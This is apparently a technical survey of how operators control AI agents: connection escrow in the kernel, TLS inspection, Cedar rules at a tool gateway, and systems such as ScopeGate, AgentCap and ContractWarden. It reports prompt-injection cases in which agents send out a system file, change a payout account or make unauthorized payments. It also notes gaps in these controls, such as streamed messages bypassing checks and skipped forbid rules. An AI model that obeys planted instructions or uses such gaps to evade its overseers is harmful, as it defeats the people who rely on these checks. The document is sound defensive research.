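In Gopalakrishna's system, each verdict applies to one socket, identified by its cookie, and can be used only once. Suppose a script looking up a parcel with a courier has a socket with the cookie 5001, and another script in the same pod has a socket with the cookie 5002. A verdict for 5001 can't release 5002, and it can't release 5001 a second time. If the approval instead let the whole pod connect to the courier, the second script could use an approval meant for the lookup. The destination can't change during the wait, because the interceptor itself opens the outside connection, to the address that the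 kernel recorded at the start.

This closes the gap for opening a connection, but one connection can carry many requests. Web clients often reuse connections, and after the release the interceptor relays everything that follows without checking it. On an encrypted connection, the verdict doesn't cover even the first request, because the first bytes contain only the messages that set up the encryption.

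Single-use verdicts also don't make a policy stricter. If the approver's rule is "allow the courier", the other script can request its own connection and get the same verdict. The approver then holds the standing permission instead of the kernel. The retailer gains something only if it writes rules that a list of addresses can't express. For example, a cap of 20 courier connections a minute would stop the script that tries to open a thousand.

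### The deadline

The interceptor enforces its own deadline, which Gopalakrishna set to one second in the tests. If no valid verdict arrives by then, the interceptor resets the connection and cancels the request ID, so a late approval has no effect. It also refuses the connection if the approver is unreachable. The system therefore fails closed, but an outage of the approver cuts the agent off from every destination, including the tool gateway. A retailer that depends on its agent would need a second approver on standby.

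A rule can also leave the decision to a person. One second is hardly enough for that, so the operator has to set a longer deadline, and the script may time out before the person answers. Gopalakrishna suggests reserving this option for ambiguous destinations and deciding all others automatically.

### Tests and speed

The 36 hostile checks on the eBPF path included one verdict with a forged signature, others issued for a different socket or destination, and others that had expired, arrived late or already been used. The interceptor rejected all of these verdicts. When Gopalakrishna stopped the approver, the interceptor refused even a connection to a destination that the policy allowed.

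Gopalakrishna measured the delay on 200 connections, one after another, on a virtual machine with two processors. The traffic never left the machine, so the figures include the delay added by the mechanism but no network delay.

| Stage | Median time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Identify the socket, process and pod | 0.87 |
| Read the first bytes | 0.10 |
| Ask the approver and receive the verdict | 2.21 |
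| Check the verdict | 0.31 |
| Connect to the destination | 0.43 |
| Whole hold | 4.29 |

Holding a connection for approval took 4.3 ms at the median and 6.8 ms at the 95th percentile. Evaluating the policy took 24 microseconds, about 0.6% of the median hold, so rules that took 40 times as long to evaluate would add less than a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from sending the request to the approver and from signatures, which a faster implementation could reduce.

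A second test ran on a single-machine Kubernetes cluster. Six pods opened 100 connections each, and the interceptor held and released all 600, at 59 per second. The median hold rose to 18 ms and the 95th percentile to 38 ms, partly because the pods, the interceptor, the approver and Kubernetes shared two processors. All 600 connections went to an allowed destination, so the test measured capacity but not blocking. An 18 ms delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each answer from its model, but a script that opens 1,000 short connections would need about 17 seconds at 59 connections per second.

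On the same cluster, Gopalakrishna found that a proxy setting restricts only the programs that use it. The fix is to remove every route except the proxy. Anthropic does this on Linux by running sandboxed commands in a network namespace with no outside connection.

*Connection Escrow* is a single-author prototype that handles only IPv4, so an operator has to block IPv6 separately. It also adds more to the trusted computing base than the 98 instructions in the kernel. The whole system has about 2,150 lines, mostly Python, and the interceptor runs with high privileges while reading bytes that a hostile program may have written. The code is still small enough to review, but a mistake in it could affect every pod on the machine.

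### Reading encrypted requests

At the kernel level, installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker may look much the same, since both can be connections to some address on port 443. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) makes this point about coding agents, which constantly need to download packages. Knowing the server's name isn't enough to tell whether a connection is safe. Docker warns users of its agent sandboxes that allowing a broad domain such as github.com allows all the content on it, including anything other users have posted.

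An operator who wants to check the request itself has to read it before encryption or after decryption, because nearly all web traffic uses TLS. This protocol encrypts the data and lets the client check the server's identity. The server presents a certificate with its name, signed by a certificate authority that the client trusts.

#### A proxy that ends the TLS session

The operator can create a private certificate authority and install its certificate in the pod. When a script connects to the courier, a proxy answers instead and presents a certificate for the courier's name, which the proxy has signed with the authority's key. The script accepts the certificate and sends its request. The proxy decrypts the request, checks it, and forwards it to the real courier over a second TLS session.

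Joos and Pradel's system blocks every outgoing connection except those to such a proxy. The proxy can check the method, full address and body of each web request. For other traffic, it may be able to check only the destination and port.

Anyone who obtains the proxy's signing key can impersonate any website to the machines that trust it, including sites the operator never meant to inspect (*Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass*, 2026). The proxy also holds every request and response unencrypted, including passwords. In a 2019 advisory to companies, the US National Security Agency named misuse of the certificate authority as the primary risk (quoted in Schneier, *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection*, 2019).

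Operators can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each sandbox its own temporary certificate authority, so that the key should be of little use elsewhere. NVIDIA's sandbox for agents does this, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*. Some programs accept only particular certificates and will refuse the proxy's. The operator must either do without these programs or exempt them from inspection and control only their destinations.

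#### A probe at the TLS library

Most programs leave encryption to a library such as OpenSSL. They pass the text to a function called SSL_write, which encrypts and sends it. Through a hook called a uprobe, an eBPF program can run whenever a process calls that function and copy the text before it is encrypted.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses such probes to observe agents. It reads an agent's exchanges with its model and links them to the programs, files and connections that follow. It makes these links by tracing which process started which, looking at what happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's answer, and matching file names and commands in the answer to later system calls. Across three programming tasks, with three runs each, it slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%.

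In one trial, an agent that was building a program followed a planted instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them into 37, and a second language model correctly identified the attack. But AgentSight observes activity and does not block it, so the file had already left the machine.

Gopalakrishna uses the same kind of probe to decide whether a request may leave the machine. The interceptor lets the script and the courier set up their TLS session as usual, and the script checks the courier's real certificate. The interceptor then holds each encrypted block until a small model has scored the text that produced it. If the model rejects the text, the interceptor resets the connection without sending the block. The interceptor has no key, so it can't decrypt the traffic.

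The interceptor therefore has to work out which text belongs to which block. A TLS block, called a record, holds up to 16 KiB of text, so a 40 KiB request becomes three records. The probe reports the length of each write, and the interceptor counts records until they cover that length. The next record belongs to a new write and needs its own score. In a test with a harmless 40 KiB request followed by a harmful one, the interceptor released three records and stopped the fourth.

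However, the prototype copies only the first 16 KiB of each write. In that test, the model scored only 16 KiB of the harmless request, and the interceptor released the other 24 KiB based on that score. Gopalakrishna proposes copying long writes in several pieces.

An earlier version scored only the first record of each connection. Gopalakrishna tested both versions with three kinds of program: one that used a shared copy of OpenSSL, one with OpenSSL built in, and one written in Go, which has its own TLS code. Each program sent a harmless request and then a harmful one on the same connection. The earlier version let the harmful request through in all three cases, and the newer version stopped it each time. A content check therefore has to cover every write. The tests give little evidence of how well the model can recognise harmful requests, because the model is a placeholder and was tested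 on a single, obvious example.

#### Whom the operator has to trust

| | Proxy that ends TLS | Probe at the TLS library |
|---|---|---|
| Where it reads the request | In the proxy, after decryption | In the agent's process, before encryption |
| Extra key | One that can impersonate any site to the pod | None |
| What the operator must trust | The proxy and the protection of its key | The kernel, the interceptor and the program that sends the request |
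| Programs it can't inspect | Those that accept only particular certificates | Those whose TLS code has no matching probe |
| If the pod runs hostile code | The proxy still receives every request, provided there is no other route, but can judge only content it can interpret | No guarantee |

With the probe, the operator avoids creating a powerful key but has to trust the program under inspection. The probe reads that program's memory, and hostile code could control what the memory contains, so the text the model scored may not be the text that was sent. If the probe captures no text, the interceptor blocks the record, so a program with an unfamiliar TLS library loses its connection. This rule doesn't protect against misleading text.

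Gopalakrishna therefore claims only that the content check works when hostile text has misled an honest agent. The claim for the connection check is stronger. Because that check runs in the kernel, it also works against hostile code, as long as the code stays inside the pod's cgroup and doesn't control the machine.

The two cases are hard to separate when an agent runs scripts. A planted instruction could lead a benign harness to run an attacker's script, and the pod would then contain hostile code. The retailer could move its scripts to a pod with no outside connections and use the probe only for the harness, whose code the retailer knows.

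For tool calls, the retailer needs neither method, because the gateway is the intended recipient and the harness's TLS session ends there anyway.

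## How does a tool gateway decide whether a call may run?

The tool gateway reads the arguments of each call, so it can enforce rules such as the retailer's $500 refund limit. AWS's version, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, evaluates rules written in the authorization language Cedar. This feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

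### One refund, step by step

Suppose the model asks to refund $42 on order 1173 for the broken kettle. The harness sends the gateway an MCP message with the tool's name and arguments, along with a signed token. The token contains claims, such as the customer's number, and a signature from the service that logged the customer in. Changing a claim without the signing key makes the signature invalid.

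1. The gateway checks the token's signature, issuer and expiry time, and rejects the call if any of them is wrong.
2. It reads the claims, which identify the customer and the agent.
3. It checks that the refund tool exists and that the arguments have the right types, for example that the amount is a whole number.
4. It looks up any other facts that the rules need, such as the age of order 1173.
5. The policy engine evaluates the rules and returns allow or deny. If it returns deny, the harness gets an error and the payment service never receives the request.
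6. The gateway attaches the retailer's credential for the payment service and forwards the call.
7. The payment service makes the refund and replies. The gateway removes anything the agent shouldn't see and passes the rest to the harness.
8. The gateway logs the decision, including any refusal.

In AWS's gateway, custom code called a request interceptor runs before the policy engine and can look up the extra facts and fetch the credential. The credential still reaches the payment service only if the policy engine allows the call.

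#### The credential

AWS's *Implement custom authentication for tools integration using request Lambda interceptor in AgentCore* describes an interceptor that takes a password from a secrets store and adds it to the outgoing request. The agent has no access to the store, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal the password. The website of another gateway, agentgateway (2026), points out that a temporary credential would be weaker because the agent would still hold a reusable secret. The harness holds the customer's token, but the payment service doesn't accept it. Someone who stole the token could use it only at the gateway, under the same rules, until it expired.

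A shared credential can probably refund any order, so every narrower limit depends on the gateway's rules being right. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, shows an alternative for an insurance company. The interceptor exchanges the user's token for temporary credentials tied to that user's role. The database then filters the records itself, even if the agent's query is too broad.

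#### The reply and the log

A reply can contain private data or planted instructions, so the gateway needs to check it before the model reads it. AWS's *Types of interceptors* describes a response interceptor that can redact a reply. If the operator turns on streaming, which sends a reply in parts, progress updates and log messages reach the agent without passing through the interceptor. Tools behind such a gateway should therefore keep sensitive data out of those messages. Since June 2026, AWS has also offered model-based checks on replies, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

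A log is good evidence after an incident only if nobody could have changed it unnoticed. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, sign each log entry and link it to the one before:

H(n) = SHA-256(entry n, H(n − 1))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If somebody changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one that entry 51 depends on. A person with the signing key could still rewrite everything from entry 50 onwards, so the retailer should keep the key and a copy of the latest hash on another machine.

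AEGIS searches each call's arguments for suspicious patterns. It added a median of 8.3 ms per call over 1,000 calls. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries with an "or" condition. Cedar rules avoid this kind of error because they test named fields, such as the amount, instead of searching for suspicious text.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

According to Cedar's documentation, a request has four parts: principal, action, resource and context. AWS's *Policy Overview* shows how the gateway fills them in. For the kettle refund, they would be:

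| Part | Meaning | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is asking | The customer, with the token's other claims attached as tags | Signed token |
| Action | What they want to do | Refund | Tool name in the call |
| Resource | What they want to do it to | The retailer's gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context | Further details | Order 1173, $42, 12 days old | Arguments and lookup |

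The resource is the gateway and not the order, so a rule about orders has to test the context.

A Cedar rule either permits or forbids. The retailer has two, shown here with shortened names:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.order_age_days > 90 };
```

The policy engine checks every rule against the request and combines the results:

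allow = (at least one permit rule matches) and (no forbid rule matches)

Three requests cover the main cases:

| Refund | Order age | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 40 days | Matches | Doesn't match | Allow |
| $300 | 120 days | Matches | Matches | Deny, because forbid overrides permit |
| $700 | 40 days | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Deny, because nothing permits it |

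Cedar also returns a list of the rules that determined the decision. For the $300 refund at 120 days, the list contains the forbid rule. For the $700 refund, it is empty, so the retailer knows that the request was denied by default.

A refund of exactly $500 is also denied by default. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement as "$500 or less", but its example rule tests for less than 500. A test with a refund of exactly $500 would catch this mistake.

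The order of the rules makes no difference, because the formula depends only on whether any rule of each kind matches. AWS reports that it has used automated reasoning to prove this property for Cedar's authorizer, along with default deny and the priority of forbid rules. A new forbid rule can therefore only reduce what the agent may do, even if the rule has an exception. For example, "Forbid refunds on old orders unless a manager is asking" doesn't let managers make such refunds; they still need a permit rule.

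Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between requests, so every evaluation ends. According to HKU SPACE's article, the delay is under a millisecond. A rule also can't query a database or change the request, so evaluating it has no side effects. AWS now also accepts rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can refer to earlier calls in the session. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* states that every valid Cedar rule is also valid in Dogwood.

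#### When a rule fails

Cedar skips a rule that causes an error. Skipping a permit rule is safe because it can only lead to a denial, but skipping a forbid rule can allow a request that the rule would have blocked. If the lookup failed and order_age_days was missing, Cedar would skip the 90-day rule, and the permit rule would still allow a $300 refund.

Cedar's documentation defends this choice. If any error caused a refusal, one faulty new rule could stop an application that had been working well with 100 others. The retailer can get the safe result by moving the age test into the permit rule:

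```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 &&
       context.input.order_age_days <= 90 };
```

Now a missing age makes the permit rule fail, so the gateway denies the refund. The retailer should keep the forbid rule as well, since it also limits any permit rules added later. The gateway can also reject calls with missing fields before Cedar evaluates them.

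### Facts the model can't change

A correct rule can still give the wrong answer if the request contains false information. The customer's identity comes from the signed token, so the model can't change it, but the model supplies the arguments and may get them wrong by mistake or by following a planted instruction.

The gateway can rely on the refund amount the model supplies because the payment service pays out the same number that the gateway checked. A model that writes 42 can only refund $42. But an order's date describes something outside the request. AWS's sample version of the 90-day rule reads that date from the tool's arguments. If the model supplies a recent date for an old order, the rule allows the refund, and paying it doesn't require the payment service to check the date again.

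The retailer's rule uses the order's age, which the gateway looks up in the order database. Similarly, a rule in HKU SPACE's article limits users in the EU to summaries of insurance claims. The interceptor finds the user's region from their identity and writes it into the arguments, overwriting any value the model supplied. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, rules can use only the arguments that a tool declares. The refund tool therefore has to declare order_age_days even though the gateway fills it in.

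The model still chooses the order number. The gateway should look up the age and owner of that order, and refuse the call if the owner isn't the customer in the token. A wrong order number could then lead only to a refund on another of that customer's recent orders.

### Hiding tools the agent can't use

When an agent asks for the list of tools, AWS's gateway leaves out those that the rules would always deny. It has no arguments to check yet, so it uses partial evaluation, which fills in the facts already known and simplifies the rest of each rule.

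Suppose the retailer also connects a warehouse agent to the gateway, and adds a condition to the refund rule that the token must name the customer-service agent. The condition becomes:

(agent is "customer-service") and (amount < 500)

For the warehouse agent, the first part is false, so the condition is false for every amount and the gateway leaves the refund tool off that agent's list. For the customer-service agent, the first part is true, which leaves only "amount < 500" to check. The gateway keeps the tool on that agent's list because some refunds could pass.

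A model could guess the name of a tool that isn't on its list, or read it in a document, and try to call it. AWS therefore overstates the benefit of a shorter list when it claims to remove a whole class of risk on the grounds that a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know about. The gateway has to check every call anyway, and AWS's does, so a guessed name gains the agent nothing. A shorter list may be more useful for reliability, since the model has fewer wrong tools to choose from.

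### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that was allowed to write to a billing file. A user without access to that file named it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Prompt injection can similarly cause an agent with a refund tool to issue a refund for someone who has no authority to grant one.

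*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent may use and deciding whether a particular call may run with particular values. A gateway that checks only tool permissions and argument types could allow a payment to an attacker, because the attacker's account number has the same format as the merchant's.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of two popular frameworks for building agents, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three could limit which tools or actions an agent had, but none checked the values in each call against a policy by default. Developers can add such a check, and the audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, so a product built on this code isn't necessarily unsafe.

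#### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, allows a call only if it passes each of these tests:

- The policy lists the tool.
- Restricted arguments, such as the account to pay, have values on an approved list.
- Any amount of money is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
- An action with lasting effects has an idempotency key, a number that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice.

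The gateway refuses any call that doesn't match its list of approved values, as well as any call that causes an error. The approved values must come from the operator, never from a model's output, or a single planted instruction could change both the call and the list.

In one test, a fixed tool call tried to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate refused the call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 hostile calls in a fixed test set. That set had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which rejected amounts above the ceiling but accepted a special value that isn't a number. The corrected version defines which amounts are acceptable and rejects everything else.

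An attacking model then had 40 attempts and received ScopeGate's reason after each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, along with 9 malformed calls and 2 harmless ones. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls, but 10 is too few to show that wrong refusals are rare. If ScopeGate wrongly refused 10% of legitimate calls, it would still pass such a test about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

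The same work measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when the planted text presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% for the 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. Choosing a better model can reduce the number of bad calls that reach the gateway.

A gateway can have the same weakness as the frameworks if its rules are too broad. HKU SPACE's article begins with a rule that permits every authenticated user to call every tool, then forbids one tool for one group of users. These rules control access to tools but don't check any values. They also give up most of the benefit of default deny, because any tool added later is allowed until someone forbids it.

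### Two sets of rules

The retailer's finance department is responsible for payments, and its support team builds the agent. If both teams edit the same set of Cedar rules, the support team can raise the refund limit by adding a permit rule. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping two sets. The owner of the data or service writes the owner policy, which sets the maximum permissions for any agent. The agent policy can only restrict those permissions further.

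When two policies apply to a call, the gateway enforces the stricter restriction. Suppose finance allows refunds under $500. If the support team sets a limit of $100 for its agent, the agent can refund less than $100. If the team sets $1,000 instead, the limit stays at $500. The agent also sees only the fields that both policies allow, and if one policy allows a call while the other holds it for approval, the gateway holds it.

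The central guarantee is:

T(owner, agent) ⊆ T(owner)

T is the set of exchanges that the policies allow, including both the calls and the data that may come back, so adding the agent policy can never allow anything that the owner policy refuses. The gateway's credential also limits what it can do at the payment service. Millstone and colleagues prove the guarantee provided that every call passes through the gateway, the agent can't choose its identity, and the software that translates calls for the policy engine includes every field the rules need. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the owner policy.

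The Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement system can also change a request or its reply instead of refusing the call. It can narrow a query before it reaches the database, remove records and fields from the reply, and hide text that looks like a password. The agent still gets the useful part of a record that contains a secret.

#### Tests with 71 tasks

Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda, a data company that runs a production version of the system. They tested a simplified version on 71 tasks with simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, two programs for tracking work requests. They ran every task three times in each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

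| Outcome (% of trials) | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same prompt plus enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3 | 57.6 | 0.2 |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| Final answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Agent made a forbidden change | 8.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Agent did the requested work | 83.2 | 79.1 | 60.9 |
| Agent did allowed work safely | 19.1 | 22.0 | 58.9 |

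The rules in the prompt made the agents more discreet in their final answers but hardly reduced how much protected data the models read. Enforcement stopped nearly all the failures. With every scenario weighted equally, it reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

Completed work fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but an agent under perfect enforcement could complete at most 83%, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy refused or held for approval. Only five tasks needed no intervention, so the test gives little information about how often the system would obstruct ordinary work, which would matter most to the retailer. The completion figures also rely on a language model's judgment, although a second judge found the same pattern.

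A further test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the protections in stages. With only the rules in the prompt, 38.1% of trials had no security failure. Controls on calls and whole records raised this to 46.7%. Removing sensitive fields raised it to 69.4%, and hiding more fields and restricting changes to records raised it to 88.6%. Hiding sensitive patterns in the remaining text raised it to 100%. In these tasks, where many records contained secrets, most of the gain came from protections applied after the gateway had decided whether a call could run.

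Two kinds of leak remained. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, the number of records that matched a query revealed something about a hidden field. The researchers suggest limiting queries on hidden fields and giving less precise counts, but they didn't test these remedies. A fault in the simulated databases also affected 116 trials, but leaving those out changed the main result only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

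### Permission for a single call

A permit rule applies until somebody deletes it. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead gives the agent a new permission, called a capability token, for each task or call. The token is a signed record that lists the agent, session, action, resource, declared purpose, expiry time and maximum number of uses. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, much like Gopalakrishna's single-use verdicts for connections.

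AgentCap issues a token only if:

1. the system hasn't locked the agent out;
2. the policy lists the tool;
3. sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source;
4. the declared purpose is one that the policy allows for the tool;
5. the agent's trust score is high enough;
6. the agent already holds tokens for any required earlier steps;
7. the new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading private data and sending messages outside.

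A separate gateway then checks the token's signature, expiry time and remaining uses, and confirms that the token matches the agent and the call. The model supplies the declared purpose, so checking it can't reveal what the agent is really doing. The check only prevents the agent from using a token for a purpose other than the one it declared.

The check on the source of arguments addresses the confused deputy problem. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and a transaction record contains a planted instruction to pay somebody else. AgentCap tracks where each value came from, so it refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in the untrusted record, but the payment can go ahead if the user also named that recipient. The policy's author has to label the trusted and untrusted sources correctly, since AgentCap has no other way to tell them apart.

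An agent can pass a token to another agent, but only for the same action and resource, and never with a later expiry time or more uses. A supervisor with permission for one payment therefore can't give a worker permission for two.

#### The trust score

The trust score starts at 0.8. Each refusal or abnormal result multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses the right to make changes after the second and gets locked out after the third. Each normal result raises the score by only 1% of its distance from 1.

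These defaults are severe. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, the same score an agent starts with. A single refused call would block payments until the agent had produced 79 normal results. An operator may accept this for a bank transfer, but with the same threshold the retailer's agent would stop making refunds after one refused call.

#### Tests on two benchmarks

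Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two similar benchmarks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054). They wrote the policies from the tool and task descriptions and didn't change them after seeing the results.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
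| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0.0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

Without attacks, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. The largest drop was with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, so even a relatively capable model can complete fewer tasks under this protection. The delay is negligible, since issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and checking it took 80.

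The researchers also tested Progent, in which a model writes the rules for each task, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but agents completed only 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% for AgentCap. Progent often limited arguments to values the model had predicted, so it blocked legitimate calls with other values.

Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o aimed only to make the agent write a certain answer, which involves no tool call for the gateway to stop. The others used tool arguments that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or sources that it hadn't marked as untrusted. Better policies could fix the last two problems.

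The zeros for GPT-5.4 come from one run per benchmark, with attacks that didn't adapt to AgentCap. The people who wrote the policies also knew which tasks the agents would do, whereas a retailer has to write rules for requests it hasn't seen.

#### What to tell the agent after a refusal

AgentCap returns the reason for a refusal so the agent can look for an allowed way to finish the task. Millstone and colleagues' system returns only a general failure, because a detailed reason could reveal the policy or the existence of protected data. In the 40-attempt test, the attacking model received ScopeGate's reasons and still did not get past its refusals. This is modest evidence that explaining simple rules does little harm. The retailer could tell the agent that a refund exceeds the limit, but give no details when a refusal concerns another customer's order.

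## Who writes the rules, and how are mistakes in them found?

Both checks enforce whatever rules they receive. If someone at the retailer types 5000 instead of 500 for the refund limit, the gateway will enforce the wrong limit. The refund rule is easy to write because it needs only a tool name and a number, but many of the rules people give agents are vaguer.

*ActPlane* (Zheng et al., June 2026) studied 64 popular software projects that have instruction files for coding agents, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The researchers used language models to split the files into 2,116 statements and label them, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 were policies, which require or forbid something or set conditions on it. The rest described the project.

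About 17% of the policies concerned only matters such as reasoning or tone. The other 83% concerned things that a system can observe, such as the contents of a file or the order of two commands. But most of these left out something a check would need:

| What is missing | Share of the 1,127 observable policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.4% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Knowledge of the project | 64.2% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |
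| Knowledge of the current task | 9.4% | "Do not update dependencies without approval." |

The check in the second example depends on which command runs the tests, and the check in the third depends on whether anyone has approved the update. Of the observable policies, 73.6% depended on the project or the task. Only about 300 of the 1,361 policies (22%) were both observable and complete as written, so a ready-made set of rules could cover no more than those.

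Within a single project, fixed rules can cover some of the remaining policies, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that they can't. Someone who knows the project can look up the test command once and write a fixed rule that works until the command changes. If someone keeps such rules current, fixed rules could cover about 91% of the observable policies, leaving only those that depend on the task. The survey covers only software projects. A customer-service agent's rules may be more complete, since they often come from procedures with stated amounts and deadlines.

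### Rules written by hand or translated from English

A security team can write the rules. AWS promotes its gateway partly by saying that security and compliance teams can set rules without changing the agent's code. Text that the agent reads can't influence such a team, but the team has to learn the details of every project, and the work is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) cites an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. The researchers who wrote that policy had coded only 23 of its rules by hand.

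AWS also lets an administrator write a rule in English and has a language model translate it into Cedar. In an example from AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, the administrator allows a user called "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500. Shortened, the result is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
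       context.input.amount < 500 };
```

English can be ambiguous in ways that Cedar can't. AWS warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable", and against the form "A or B and C". Suppose the retailer's administrator writes, "Allow a refund if the customer is Platinum or the item is damaged and the amount is under $100", and a Platinum customer asks for $300. The gateway should refuse if the limit applies to both Platinum customers and damaged items, but allow the refund if the limit applies only to damaged items. The administrator has to say which reading is right.

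AWS's article on choosing Cedar describes two checks on the translation. A program first builds a schema, a list of the available tools and their arguments, from the tools' MCP descriptions. Cedar rejects any rule that doesn't fit the schema, such as one that names a nonexistent tool. A second program, Cedar Analysis, then looks for logical errors, such as conditions that no request could meet. The model uses the results to correct its translation.

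A rule can pass such checks and still be wrong. *RAISE* (2026) gives the example of a requirement about managers who issue payments, with an exception for the corporate network. A natural way to write the exception in Cedar is as a separate permit rule, which is valid but also lets managers on that network make payments after hours, against the requirement, because one matching permit is enough to allow a request. Even frontier models struggle to get a policy right on the first try. A small model with 9 billion parameters did better than frontier models on new scenarios after it was trained with rewards for policies that passed verification.

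Translated rules can also be too strict. Mondl and colleagues had a model translate the 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, then checked recordings of agents at work against the result. In 86 of the recorded runs, an agent that was doing an ordinary task and already had the 23 handwritten checks tried to change a record. The new rules would have blocked 85 of those runs. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change.

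Mondl and colleagues count these blocks as violations that the handwritten checks missed. They may be right, but the test didn't measure whether an agent could still do useful work under the new rules. They also warn that developers switch off protections that are too restrictive. A trial period in which the gateway records its decisions without blocking anything would reveal such rules early.

### Rules the agent writes

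Zheng and colleagues propose letting the agent write its own rules, because it already reads the project and knows the current task. It can find out, for example, that "the full test suite" means a particular command. In their system, the agent writes the rules in a small, purpose-built language, and an eBPF program enforces them in the kernel.

In one test, an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote rules for the 607 policies in the researchers' survey that the kernel could enforce. For each rule, it read the policy, the project it came from and a guide to the rule language. All 607 rules compiled, two of them only after a retry. The work took 34 minutes and cost about $0.028 per policy, or $17 in total. The researchers estimate that an engineer would cost about $11 per rule, or nearly $6,700 in total.

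Compiling shows only that a rule is written in correct form, so a rule that checks for the wrong test command still compiles. Two other agents therefore cross-checked all the translations, and people reviewed 100 of them. The researchers don't report how many errors these reviews found.

A separate test of 38 rules gives a better idea of their quality. Enforcement interfered with 18 runs that followed the rules, and in 17 of these the translated rule was too broad. It also failed to correct 28 violations, some because a rule was too narrow. The translating agent then saw the evidence from those 28 runs and revised its rules once, which fixed 26 of the 28. This is encouraging, but the retest used the same cases the agent had just seen.

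An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones, by mistake or because of a planted instruction. Zheng and colleagues therefore separate rules by when they take effect. The agent can't change any rule loaded before it starts, and rules it adds later can only restrict it further, so the earlier rules still apply in full even if the agent writes nothing useful. This resembles the owner and agent policies at the tool gateway.

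### A contract for each task

The fourth possible author is a person who approves a short list of permissions before each task. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, use a list of assets, meaning files and folders that somebody has declared in advance. Each asset gets one of three settings:

- **allow** adds no restriction.
- **deny** blocks access to the asset.
- **no_egress** lets the agent use the asset, but cuts off network access for any process that reads it.

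Suppose the retailer wants an agent to write a report on returns from files on one machine. The product catalogue could be "allow", the order data "no_egress" and the payroll folder "deny". The system sets this up as follows:

1. A model reads the list of assets and proposes a setting for each.
2. A person confirms or changes every setting.
3. A privileged program checks that the contract covers each asset exactly once.
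4. A launcher creates a process for the task but holds it before any untrusted code can run.
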